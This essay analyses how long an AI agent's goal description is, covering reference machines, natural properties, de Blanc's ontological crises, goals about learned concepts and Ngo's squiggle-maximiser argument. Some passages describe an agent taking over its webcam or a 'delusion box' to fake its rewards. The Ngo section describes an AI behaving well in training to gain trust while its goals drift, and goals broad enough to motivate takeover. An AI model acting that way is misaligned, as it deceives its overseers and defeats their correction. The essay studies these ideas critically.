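
Müller illustrates the problem of names with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of its exact state, we have to write the state as a string. We could list the particles' positions before their velocities, or the velocities first, or use a different number format. A computer can convert any of these encodings into any other, but the resulting strings may have different complexities. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. This conclusion is less secure than his theorem about the random walk, because it assumes that no encoding is better than another. Anyone who thinks the world favours certain encodings will reject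 it.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful". They consider a simpler requirement, that an acceptable computer and some reference computer must each be able to emulate the other with a short program. But we would still have to choose the reference computer, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same objection.

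Leike and Hutter also show how much the choice of computer can matter for an agent. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world, gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Changing the computer changes the number of mistakes made by a system that only predicts by at most a constant, but they prove that no such limit holds for AIXI.

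In the main example, the computer gives a very short description to a world where any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from it, so it never finds out that departing wouldn't have this effect. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such an agent may get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

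Requiring short emulators doesn't reliably exclude this computer. By Leike and Hutter's figures, it can emulate the reference computer with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits if ε is one thousandth. The emulator in the other direction must describe the policy, ε and the reference computer. If the policy is "do nothing", its description is very short.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds, has the same weakness. For a suitably chosen computer, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines, but nobody has found a definition of "reasonable" that doesn't start from a machine someone already considers reasonable.

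### Natural properties and natural abstractions

The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, any set of objects has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set, so being bleven is as much a property as being even. Lewis therefore distinguished the perfectly natural properties from all the others. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, he would rank negative charge, which may be perfectly natural, far above the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

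Lewis ranked the remaining properties by description length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports that he counted one property as more natural than another if it had a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. If he was right, there is a preferred set of basic words, and a goal's length doesn't depend on who describes it.

Even then, the length would also depend on the grammar. "Bleven" means "even or above 6, but not both". In a language with a symbol for "one or the other, but not both", the definition needs only that symbol and two words, "even" and "above 6". In a language with only "and", "or" and "not", it becomes "even and not above 6, or above 6 and not even", which uses each word twice. At 4 bits a word, not counting symbols, the length rises from 8 bits to 16. That increase of 8 bits is more than the 6 bits the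 AI saved by learning "even".

A more serious difficulty is that a goal's length in the preferred language may be a poor guide to how much an agent has to store. If the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, even the thermostat's goal is long in that language, though people remember it easily. Philosophers also disagree about whether to distinguish natural properties from others at all. According to Dorr and Hawthorne, some have adopted the distinction enthusiastically, while others think it has made metaphysics worse.

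The AI researcher John Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions doesn't require the preferred concepts to be fundamental. He observes that most details of a system have little effect on anything far away. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on a thermometer across the room depends on a few summary quantities such as temperature. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different kinds of agent will learn roughly the same summaries, because they need them to make predictions.

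If the hypothesis is true, agents that learn from the same world will have similar concepts, and a short program will be enough to translate between them. That would be a good reason to expect a small constant for such agents, even though no theorem guarantees it. U_bad would not be a counterexample, because it didn't learn its special string from experience.

But two agents can share a concept and still give it different lengths. One may use 4 bits for "even" because it has sixteen concepts, while the other uses 10 because it has 1,024. The hypothesis is also about concepts that help with prediction, and an agent can have a goal that requires a distinction it would never need for predicting anything, as with the collector's 1,000 books chosen without a pattern.

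### Complexity as a product of the vocabulary

A vocabulary of 1,024 words can have one word for every set of numbers from 1 to 10, including the empty set. If all the codes are the same length, "even", "bleven" and every other set take 10 bits each, so no goal is simpler than another. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (not the Bennett who wrote about the thermostat) generalises this point in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024).

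In Bennett's framework, each word in a vocabulary is true in some set of possible states of the world, and a statement combines words that can all be true together. Bennett measures the complexity of a behaviour by the number of words in the shortest statement that specifies it. A vocabulary usually contains only some of the possible words, and Bennett calls the resulting view of the world an abstraction layer. If the vocabulary contains every possible word, every statement has a single word that is true in exactly the same states, so every behaviour has a complexity of one word. Bennett concludes that differences in complexity are an artefact of abstraction.

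He still has to explain why simple theories tend to predict better in practice. He attributes their success to "weakness", meaning that a policy rules out as little as possible while still fitting the examples. He cites earlier experiments in which choosing the weakest policies instead of the simplest improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500%. Programmers design languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms, so both tend to produce vocabularies in which weak policies have short descriptions. As a result, short descriptions correlate with successful generalisation but don't cause it.

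This could explain why people have a word for "even" but not for "bleven". However, Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and he gives only a brief, partly speculative argument about how vocabularies arise. "Illusion" also seems too strong for the differences that remain. Every real agent has a limited vocabulary, as Bennett accepts, and limited memory. An AI with 8 bits of memory for its goal can store the 4-bit code for "even", but not ten yes-or-no answers.

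Carlsmith calls the opposite view "simplicity realism": simplicity is objective, and the various measures all track it imperfectly. He thinks the view may have some merit, since his impression is that different measures often give similar results, but he adds that this agreement could have many explanations. For example, people may have designed the languages for similar purposes. Most programming languages have an operator that gives the remainder after division, so "even" would be shorter than "bleven" in all of them whether or not simplicity was objective.

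Carlsmith therefore doesn't assume simplicity realism, and he points out that without it, specifying which kind of simplicity one means matters more. For neural networks, he often prefers to count the parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm. This avoids rewriting the algorithm in an arbitrary programming language, and training has to work with the available parameters anyway. The count still depends on the network's architecture, but anyone studying a particular network can take that as given.

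## A diamond-making agent: what happens when its concepts change

When the AI that chose numbers from 1 to 10 learned the word "even", its goal got shorter but still covered the same five numbers. Learning can also replace an agent's whole ontology. The old goal may then apply to nothing, because the things it was about no longer appear in the agent's model of the world.

The usual example is an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an AI alignment article on the website Arbital, uses diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, with the amount measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article also assumes the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals like itself, so that the main difficulty left is stating the goal.

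The programmers could still fail because they don't know what the world is ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. Even if the programmers knew all of physics, they might be unable to find diamond in the agent's model of the world, because the agent learned that model and stores it in its own format.

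AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable world, shows how hard it can be to interpret such a model. A program that correctly predicts the images from AIXI's webcam presumably represents the objects in front of the camera somehow. But the programmers know only what the program's outputs mean, and they have no general rule for finding the number of carbon atoms from its internal workings.

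### Atoms that turn out not to be basic

Suppose the programmers choose the format themselves. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they make the agent consider only universes made of atoms. In the model, each atom has a number for its element, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A few lines of code can then count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

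This agent can never believe in quantum physics. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, made of ordinary atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. It is unclear what the agent would do in our universe, but its goal no longer concerns the diamonds here.

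We would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to count such structures instead. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding". The article treats it as an open problem and adds that the problem can arise without new physics. An agent with limited computing power would think of an aeroplane in terms of wings and use atoms only for chemistry. As it learns, it will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it revises its understanding of the laws of nature.

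### De Blanc's translation map

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when its goal may not be well defined in its new ontology. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer calculate how good a state is.

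De Blanc proposed a method for models with a finite number of states. The agent's goal is a utility function U on the states of its old ontology, O₀. To carry the goal over to a new ontology, O₁, the agent looks for a translation map φ that relates each state of O₁ to states of O₀. It then evaluates a new state by translating it with φ and applying U to the result. This gives a utility function on O₁, written U∘φ.

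A new state may not match any single old state, so φ assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones. The translated utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly one to one. He therefore also looked for a map in the other direction and required each model to be able to simulate the other. He called this second map φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse.

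For each action x, let Tˣ be the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another, and let A be the matrix of probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state. De Blanc chose φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the sum of these terms:

- D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ), added up over all actions, which is small if the old model predicts the new model's movements well
- D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹), added up over all actions, which is the same test with the models exchanged
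- D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) and D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), which are small if both models predict the same observations.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his explanation in words matches the terms above.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that can move left or right in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. If it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

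A program started from random maps and repeatedly made small improvements. It got stuck at several different solutions, so de Blanc reported the best of ten runs:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
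| Probability of old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives a utility of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others. The translated goal therefore gives 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to the others, so the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc points out that this agrees with intuition.

The goal probably carried over largely because it happened to be about a place the agent's sensors can recognise in both models. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so a map that sent new cell 5 to any old cell except the one at the right end would predict the wrong observation.

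The middle of the corridor is harder to translate. By de Blanc's figures, an agent that starts in new cell 3 has only a 0.276 probability of being translated back to cell 3, while cell 2 (0.360) and cell 4 (0.355) are each more likely. De Blanc nevertheless observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original state.

The old model also predicts poorly from there. If the agent moves right from new cell 3, it arrives in cell 4. To predict this with the old model, we translate cell 3 into an almost even mixture of old cells 2 and 3, move both to the right and translate back. The result is a probability of 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.496 for the right end. This overestimates the chance of reaching the end because the old corridor is one cell shorter.

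### A goal in the middle of the corridor

De Blanc worked out only the goal at the right end, but his φ can also translate other goals. The following calculation is not in his paper. Suppose the old goal was to be in the third of the four cells, so that U is 0, 0, 1, 0. The translated utilities are then the third row of the table:

0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0

Under the old goal, a cell either counted or didn't, but the new goal is graded, and the middle cell is worth about half as much as the cell to its right.

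This makes the agent prefer to step left, although nothing in its original goal favoured one side. It can't stand still in the middle of the corridor, because every action moves it left or right. In the old corridor, it could be in cell 3 every second step, and it made no difference whether it spent the other steps in cell 2 or cell 4. In the new corridor, alternating between cells 4 and 3 earns an average of 0.748 per step, but alternating between cells 4 and 5 earns only 0.5.

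Rounding the utilities to 0 and 1 would make the goal exact again, but the middle cell's place in the goal would then depend on chance. The values 0.496 and 0.503 are so close to a half that a slightly different run of the program might have put each on the other side of it.

### The length of a translated goal

The description length of the new goal has a simple upper bound:

K(U∘φ) ≤ K(U) + K(φ) + c

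To prove it, take the shortest program that outputs U and the shortest program that outputs φ. Write a third program that runs both, uses φ to translate each new state and calculates its average utility under U. The third program works in the same way for every U and φ, so its length is a constant c. The three together output U∘φ, and the shortest program for U∘φ can't be longer than that. (This assumes that each program marks its own end. Otherwise, we need a few more bits to show where one stops and the next begins.)

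For the diamond maximiser, U has a short description if the concepts of atoms and bonds are already available. But φ has to specify which states of the quantum fields count as a carbon atom and which count as a bond. The bound therefore allows the new goal's description to be as long as the theory that connects chemistry with quantum physics, even though the programmers' instruction is still "maximise diamond".

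The actual length may be much lower than the bound. In the corridor, it takes 2 bits to pick out one of four old cells. The map φ has 20 entries, but each column adds up to 1, so 15 of them determine the rest. At three decimal places, each takes about 10 bits, so the map takes about 150 bits and the bound is about 152 bits plus c. But the goal "0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0" is only five numbers, which take about 50 bits, and "new cell 5" takes 3 bits.

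A translation can even make a goal shorter. If φ maps every new state to the same old state, U∘φ is constant, however long U was. An agent that wants to reach the edge of the earth is in roughly this position once it learns that the earth is round, because no place it could go would bring it closer to its goal than any other.

The length also depends on what else the agent has. In de Blanc's method, a fixed procedure calculates φ from the two models. For an agent that still has both, the new goal needs only U and that procedure:

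K(U∘φ | O₀, O₁) ≤ K(U) + c′

Here c′ is the length of the procedure, including any random starting values. By this measure, a change of ontology adds only a constant to the goal's length, as long as the agent keeps its old model. A diamond maximiser that designs materials would also need the theory connecting chemistry with quantum physics to make predictions, so the theory wouldn't have to count as part of the goal.

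But some of the information in φ may not come from either model. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Either answer fits a goal that was written before anyone had heard of neutrons. Specifying the answer takes one bit, but it could determine what the agent does with a large amount of material. Arbital's article compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the features we associate with people.

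De Blanc's criterion would probably count carbon-14 as carbon, because it is chemically so similar to ordinary carbon. But the criterion measures how well the models predict each other, which may not be what the programmers cared about.

### Goals about percepts

An agent can avoid translating its goal if the goal concerns only its percepts, the data from its sensors. De Blanc notes that the set of possible percepts stays the same when the agent's theories change. AIXI, for example, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. This goal is short, and it doesn't get longer when the agent learns new physics.

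But the goal is then no longer about diamonds. An agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can take control of its webcam and show them to itself. De Blanc rejects percept-based goals for this reason. Designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports a more formal argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects at each step without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it provides the maximum reward if it exists. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box once

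P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.9, P has to be above about 0.91. The agent can become almost certain that the box exists by exploring, and it will then use the box. Hibbard cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs.

Even an agent's percepts can change if someone replaces its sensors. De Blanc's method assumes that the sensors stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when they don't. If the goal is about the output of a particular camera, it needs a translation after all when engineers install a different one.

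### Goals about learned concepts

Hibbard instead proposes defining the goal over the model that the agent learns. The programmers can't know this model in advance, so they write a specification, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches it. Hibbard gives the example "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". In chess, programmers can write the goal directly because they know the whole environment.

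He shows how this works in a world with three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them, and its goal is to make one of its outputs match the third. The observations usually follow a cycle of seven steps. Two on/off variables have only four combined states, too few to track seven steps, so the agent learns that there must be a third variable. The specification "the variable I don't observe" then refers to that variable.

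This agent can replace its observations with false ones, but it has no reason to. At every step, the world has a 1% chance of departing from the cycle. If the agent stopped watching, the chance that no departure had occurred would fall to about half after 69 steps. It would then guess the hidden variable less accurately, and its utility depends on accurate guesses. Hibbard concedes that in a perfectly predictable world, the agent would not need to keep watching once it had learned the rules.

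The programmers give up certainty that the goal will refer to anything, because the specification may match nothing in the learned model. It may also match several things. Hibbard calls the need for assumptions about the match an "unavoidable complexity". The specification may be short, but the agent also needs a program that finds the match, and for "John Smith" that program has to recognise a person. The programmers don't have to write a new program after each change of ontology, though, because the agent can run the same one on its new model.

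If the agent already has a concept of diamond, the goal can be very short. Arbital's article describes a hypothetical model in which diamond is category 803,844. About 20 bits can identify one of a million categories, so the goal could be a 20-bit pointer to that category. But the pointer becomes useless if the agent renumbers its categories, and ambiguous if the agent splits diamond into two categories.

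The article suggests several ways of finding the concept again. A program could search for the concept's structure, such as objects made of three kinds of smaller parts, six of each, and bonded to four similar objects. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would then need to find them in its new ontology, which raises the same problem.

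A commenter on the article objects that the whole problem comes from writing the goal by hand. The commenter argues that an agent has to learn what "programmer" means from experience, so when its model of physics changes, the same learning process should update its beliefs about what the word refers to. The commenter accepts that it may be hard to make an agent care about the outside world at all, but finds ontology a strange way to describe that difficulty.

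The objection seems right for ordinary cases, since people who learned that water is H₂O could still identify water. The objection is weaker for carbon-14, where the agent can know all the facts and still not know whether they matter to its goal.

### When concepts carry over

A goal about a learned concept is safer if the concept is likely to survive a change of theory. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept will survive. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different hidden variables to do so. Each agent's variable has to account for all the interaction between the two parts, so that the parts are independent once the variable's value is known.

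Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of calculating her variable from Bob's, whichever permitted variable he uses, only if each of the two parts of the world determines hers on its own. This is necessary because Bob could use either part as his variable. The condition is also sufficient.

Temperature approximately meets this condition. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature reading, and distant regions are nearly independent apart from that shared temperature. So if de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent switches to a quantum model that makes the same predictions about two such regions and explains how they are related, the new model must contain the information needed to calculate temperature.

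The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 tosses and checks whether heads or tails was more common in each. The result is usually the same for both. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

This doesn't solve every ontological crisis. Variables that meet the conditions don't always exist, and the two agents have to make the same predictions about the parts in question. De Blanc's two corridors don't meet this second requirement, because the number of steps from one end to the other differs between them. A diamond's crystal structure may meet the conditions, since any piece of the stone reveals it, but the total amount of diamond in the universe does not, because no single piece reveals the total. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the translation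 is or how to find it.

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about the translations themselves. As a language model processes a text, it calculates a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a list of weights that turns the hidden state into a score for a concept, such as whether a statement is true. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted a linear map between two models' hidden states, using 12,800 texts without labels for the concept, and then used probes from one model in the other.

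The translated probe has the same form as U∘φ. The map converts the second model's hidden state into the first model's, and the first model's probe scores the result. Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes.

Here again, the bound can be loose. If both hidden states contain 4,000 numbers, the map contains 16 million, but the translated probe contains only 4,000 and can be used without the map once it has been calculated.

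Sadeghi and Becker also translated directions for steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the hidden state to push the model's output towards a concept. The translated directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the second model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. An agent might therefore find it easier to recognise an old concept in its new ontology than to act on it. But the comparisons all involve the same three models, the percentages measure different things, and some of the loss may come from errors in the map.

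The closest comparison to a single agent becoming more capable may be a small and a large model of the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with directions from Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In most cases, the effects were similar to those of the large model's own directions.

These results are encouraging for the problem of an unknown format. They provide less evidence about a change in fundamental physics, because models trained on similar human writing have probably all learned that diamond is made of carbon atoms.

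## An agent that copies one small pattern: whether goals shorten as reasoning improves

De Blanc's translation map lets an agent carry an old goal over to new concepts, and the translated goal can be longer or shorter than the original. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that goals tend to get shorter as agents reason better, and that an agent whose goal shortens far enough may end up with one that has no value to anyone else.

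His example is a "squiggle maximiser", an AI that tries to fill the universe with copies of a small pattern that means nothing to people, such as a molecule of a certain shape. The idea comes from the better-known paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the usual story, someone told it to make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, says he originally meant an AI that developed a goal nobody intended, which happened to involve tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

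Ngo offered the argument as a version of Yudkowsky's ideas in terms that made sense to him. He didn't claim that he endorsed it or that Yudkowsky would.

### Ngo's argument

Ngo begins with the idea that intelligence requires compression. He describes intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns in the world. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels, for example, can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. Ngo infers that strong forces will push a superintelligent agent to compress its representations, however it was trained. An agent has to represent its goals somehow, so he assumes that these forces act on goals as well as beliefs.

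He then asks which goals would be simplest for such an agent, and suggests that they add up over separate parts. Suppose we divide space into regions r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_N, and let v(r) be the number of squiggles in region r. The squiggle maximiser's utility function is

U = v(r₁) + v(r₂) + … + v(r_N)

To describe U, we need only v, plus a way of dividing up space and the instruction to add. We don't have to explain how events in one region affect the value of events in another. A goal can also be a sum over periods of time, possible worlds or the features of an outcome.

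Ngo also expects the simplest goals to have a broad scope. Limiting the goal "make as many squiggles as possible" to "in this room" requires a definition of "room", a concept that depends on human customs and has many unclear cases, such as whether a room includes its doorway. Ngo thinks it would be easier to define "on this planet" precisely, or "in our light cone", which here means the part of the universe that we could ever affect.

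Removing every limit from a goal may not simplify it further. Ngo thought it would until the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that utility functions without an upper bound violate conditions for rational choice. Ngo took this as a sign that such goals have hidden complexity.

If an agent's goals keep getting shorter, and the shortest ones are broad sums over small parts, the agent will drift towards something like squiggles. Developers would penalise an AI for making squiggles in training, but this may not prevent the drift. An AI that understands its situation may behave well during training so that people will trust it later. It would behave in much the same way whatever its long-term goal was, so the penalties would do little to correct that goal. Regularisation, which covers training techniques that favour simple networks, could continue to shorten the goal. Ngo concludes that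 an AI's goals could move steadily further from what its developers wanted without any change in its behaviour.

### Sums and short descriptions

A goal can have a short description even if its score isn't the sum of separate scores for each part. Checkmate depends on several pieces at once, so we can't test for it by scoring each square separately and adding the scores, but the test takes only about 100 bytes once the rules are available. A goal can also be a sum over parts and have a very long description, for example if each of a million regions has its own arbitrary weight. Ngo claims only that the two properties probably go together, and he calls such arguments vague and speculative.

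The kinds of sum are easy to confuse. He suggested that a risk-averse agent might have a goal that doesn't add up over possible worlds, and a commenter corrected him. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of squiggles prefers a guaranteed 100 squiggles, worth 10, to a coin toss between none and 300, worth about 8.7 on average. That average is still a sum over possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. The goal instead fails to add up over space, because two regions with 100 squiggles each are together worth √200, or about 14.1, rather than 20. Yet the square root adds almost nothing to the length of the goal's description.

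Another commenter doubted that any goal about the state of the universe is simple for an AI. An AI turns digital inputs into digital outputs, so a goal about those, such as AIXI's goal of maximising its reward signal, might be simpler than one about molecules. So even if Ngo is right that goals get shorter, they may not end up as squiggles.

### Why the pattern would be small

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that it doesn't matter whether the squiggles are small and simple. An AI that builds giant mechanical clocks would be just as bad if the clocks had no value even to someone with very broad sympathies.

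He does think small patterns are more likely than chance, but because of limited resources rather than compression. If an agent scores one point for each object of the right kind and has a limited amount of matter, it gets the most points by making each object as small as the definition allows. He compares this with people who buy cookies for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars so they have money left for other things.

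By this reasoning, small products don't indicate a short goal. Suppose an object counts only if it meets a list of arbitrary conditions that takes 10,000 bits to write down. The agent will still look for the smallest object that meets all the conditions and fill space with copies of it. Someone who found the copies would see one small pattern, as with the squiggle maximiser, and could easily underestimate the length of the goal.

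Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky put the odds at 1 to 3, or one chance in four, but said he had never considered the question before and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

He also said it wouldn't shock him if such an AI had goals far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, might create preferences much faster than evolution and human learning did. The AI might then keep a good share of them after thinking them over, although he considered this much less likely. Accidental details in the AI's first attempts to reflect on its goals might also become permanent. Ngo later noted that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression, so the claim that goals get shorter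 is better treated as Ngo's reconstruction than as Yudkowsky's view.

### The comparison with hedonic utilitarianism

The main example of a reasoner moving towards a short goal comes from moral philosophy. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent learns to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. He considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire misaligned goals broad enough to make taking over the world attractive.

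Utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, have gone through a process like this. They may start with separate values, such as honesty, dignity and kindness, and later see them as rules that usually promote welfare. They behave much as before in everyday life, but may reach very different verdicts about unusual cases.

Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare is. Some say it consists of several goods, which requires a long list. Others count only whether people get what they want. This definition is shorter, but it counts a seemingly pointless wish as much as any other, and "wanting" still needs a definition. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. Ngo sees these theories as different compromises between simplicity and keeping the values people already have.

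The most extreme hedonic utilitarians don't mind whether pleasure occurs in human minds. They talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If scientists discovered which small brain circuit produces the most happiness, these utilitarians would want to make copies of it. Ngo therefore describes the squiggle hypothesis as the idea that AI systems will have similar motives, but will want to copy a pattern that appeals to people even less.

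The comparison shows that a reasoner can arrive at a goal of this form, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Ngo says that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, but cites no data. When a commenter objected that most people who call themselves hedonic utilitarians aren't fully committed, Ngo agreed, though he still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. Another commenter had the impression that many self-described utilitarians still have their other values, and that a part of their mind that reasons in words seems to fight with the other parts and sometimes suppress them.

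People may also simplify their morals for reasons that don't apply to AI. Commenters suggested that philosophers gain status from elegant theories, that scientific education teaches a habit of systematising, and that people can reason explicitly only with fairly short rules. If the last of these is the main reason, a mind that could handle longer rules would have less need to simplify, and better reasoning could lead to longer goals.

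Pleasure may not be a short goal. One word is enough to specify it to someone who has felt pleasure, but a definition that picks out the right brain circuits from all possible arrangements of matter could be very long.

### From compressed to systematic

In a follow-up, Ngo revised the claim that intelligence requires compression, because highly compressed knowledge can be slow to use. One could in theory derive all of chemistry from the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, but it is very hard to use that theory to predict what most everyday objects will do. People and language models therefore store a huge number of facts that they could in principle derive, and Ngo expects superintelligent systems to do the same. A new theory can then increase the amount an agent stores, because the agent keeps the old facts too.

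He illustrates this with a park ranger who knows many facts about the animals in the park and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger could forget some of the facts and work them out again when necessary, but remembering them is more useful. The theory mainly helps to organise the facts. It supplies categories such as kin altruism (helping relatives at a cost to oneself) and makes it easier to predict how newly arrived animals will behave.

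Suppose the facts take 10,000 bits, the theory takes 500, and the ranger could derive 8,000 bits of the facts from the theory. The ranger's memory now holds 10,500 bits, which is more than before, although the shortest description of its contents may be much shorter. Their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 2,500 bits, 500 for the theory and 2,000 for the facts it doesn't cover, because K ignores the time needed for the derivations.

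Ngo replaced "compressed" with "systematic". An agent's representations are systematic to the extent that they form a hierarchy in which the agent could derive the ones at the bottom from simple ones at the top. He compares a mind with simple representations to a company with few employees, and a mind with systematic ones to a company with few competing centres of power. He admits that he can't justify the revised claim rigorously.

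The revision makes the argument more plausible but weakens its conclusion. A systematic agent may have a short top-level principle and still keep many specific values. Whether it ends up pursuing squiggles depends on what it does when the principle conflicts with one of those values. If the ranger's theory predicts that a bird will lay two eggs and the ranger finds three, the ranger should correct the theory, but no observation can settle whether an agent should give up its principle or the specific value.

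### Three changes that can look alike

Ngo and his critics often discussed three different changes together:

- Recoding: the agent wants exactly what it wanted before, but stores the goal in fewer bits.
- Replacement: the agent gives up its goal for a different, shorter one.
- Merging: an agent with many goals comes to have fewer.

Suppose an agent stores a yes-or-no verdict for each of 1,000 situations, which takes 1,000 bits. It then finds a principle that takes 100 bits to state and matches 960 of the verdicts. Naming one situation out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the agent can list the 40 exceptions in about 400 bits. The principle and the list together take about 500 bits and preserve every verdict, so the agent has shortened the description of its goal without changing the goal. If it drops the list, the description shrinks to 100 bits, but 40 verdicts change, so the agent now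 has a different goal.

Moral philosophers face this choice when a thought experiment conflicts with their theory. Ngo observes that some complicate the theory, as followers of moral rules often do, while others, especially utilitarians, accept the surprising verdict. Lossless compression shortens the agent's goals only to 500 bits. To reach squiggles, the agent must also be willing to drop exceptions.

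### Recoding

The commenter who gave the example of even numbers argued that Ngo had shown only that the agent recodes its goal in new concepts. A more powerful ontology shortens the descriptions of almost everything the agent can think about, including its goal. The agent doesn't search through possible goals for the shortest one. If we translate its new goal back into the old concepts, we should get roughly the old goal.

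Other readers made the same point, suggesting that compression should preserve whatever it compresses. One reply was that compression preserves past data but doesn't determine what happens with new data. An agent that has recoded its goal as "even" can therefore apply it to numbers that were never on its list.

An agent can also shorten its goals by deleting a value that never affects its choices. One commenter imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He would always lose far more money and power by killing than the thrill is worth to him, so he can train himself out of the urge and make the same choices as before. But this is recoding only if his love of money and power would outweigh the urge in every situation. If he might one day be able to kill without consequences, deleting the urge changes what he would do then.

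We can test whether a change is only recoding by comparing the agent's choices before and after it in as many situations as possible, including ones far from its usual experience. A single different choice shows that more than the encoding has changed, provided the agent's beliefs about that situation are the same. If its beliefs have also changed, it may have found a better way to reach the same goal.

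Disagreement about what to measure makes this question harder to answer. One commenter said that "dog" is already highly compressed in a mind that recognises dogs, because a single active neuron can represent it. Ngo replied that every concept with its own neuron would then be equally simple. He prefers to count everything the agent needs to use the concept, such as its representations of fur, noses and barking.

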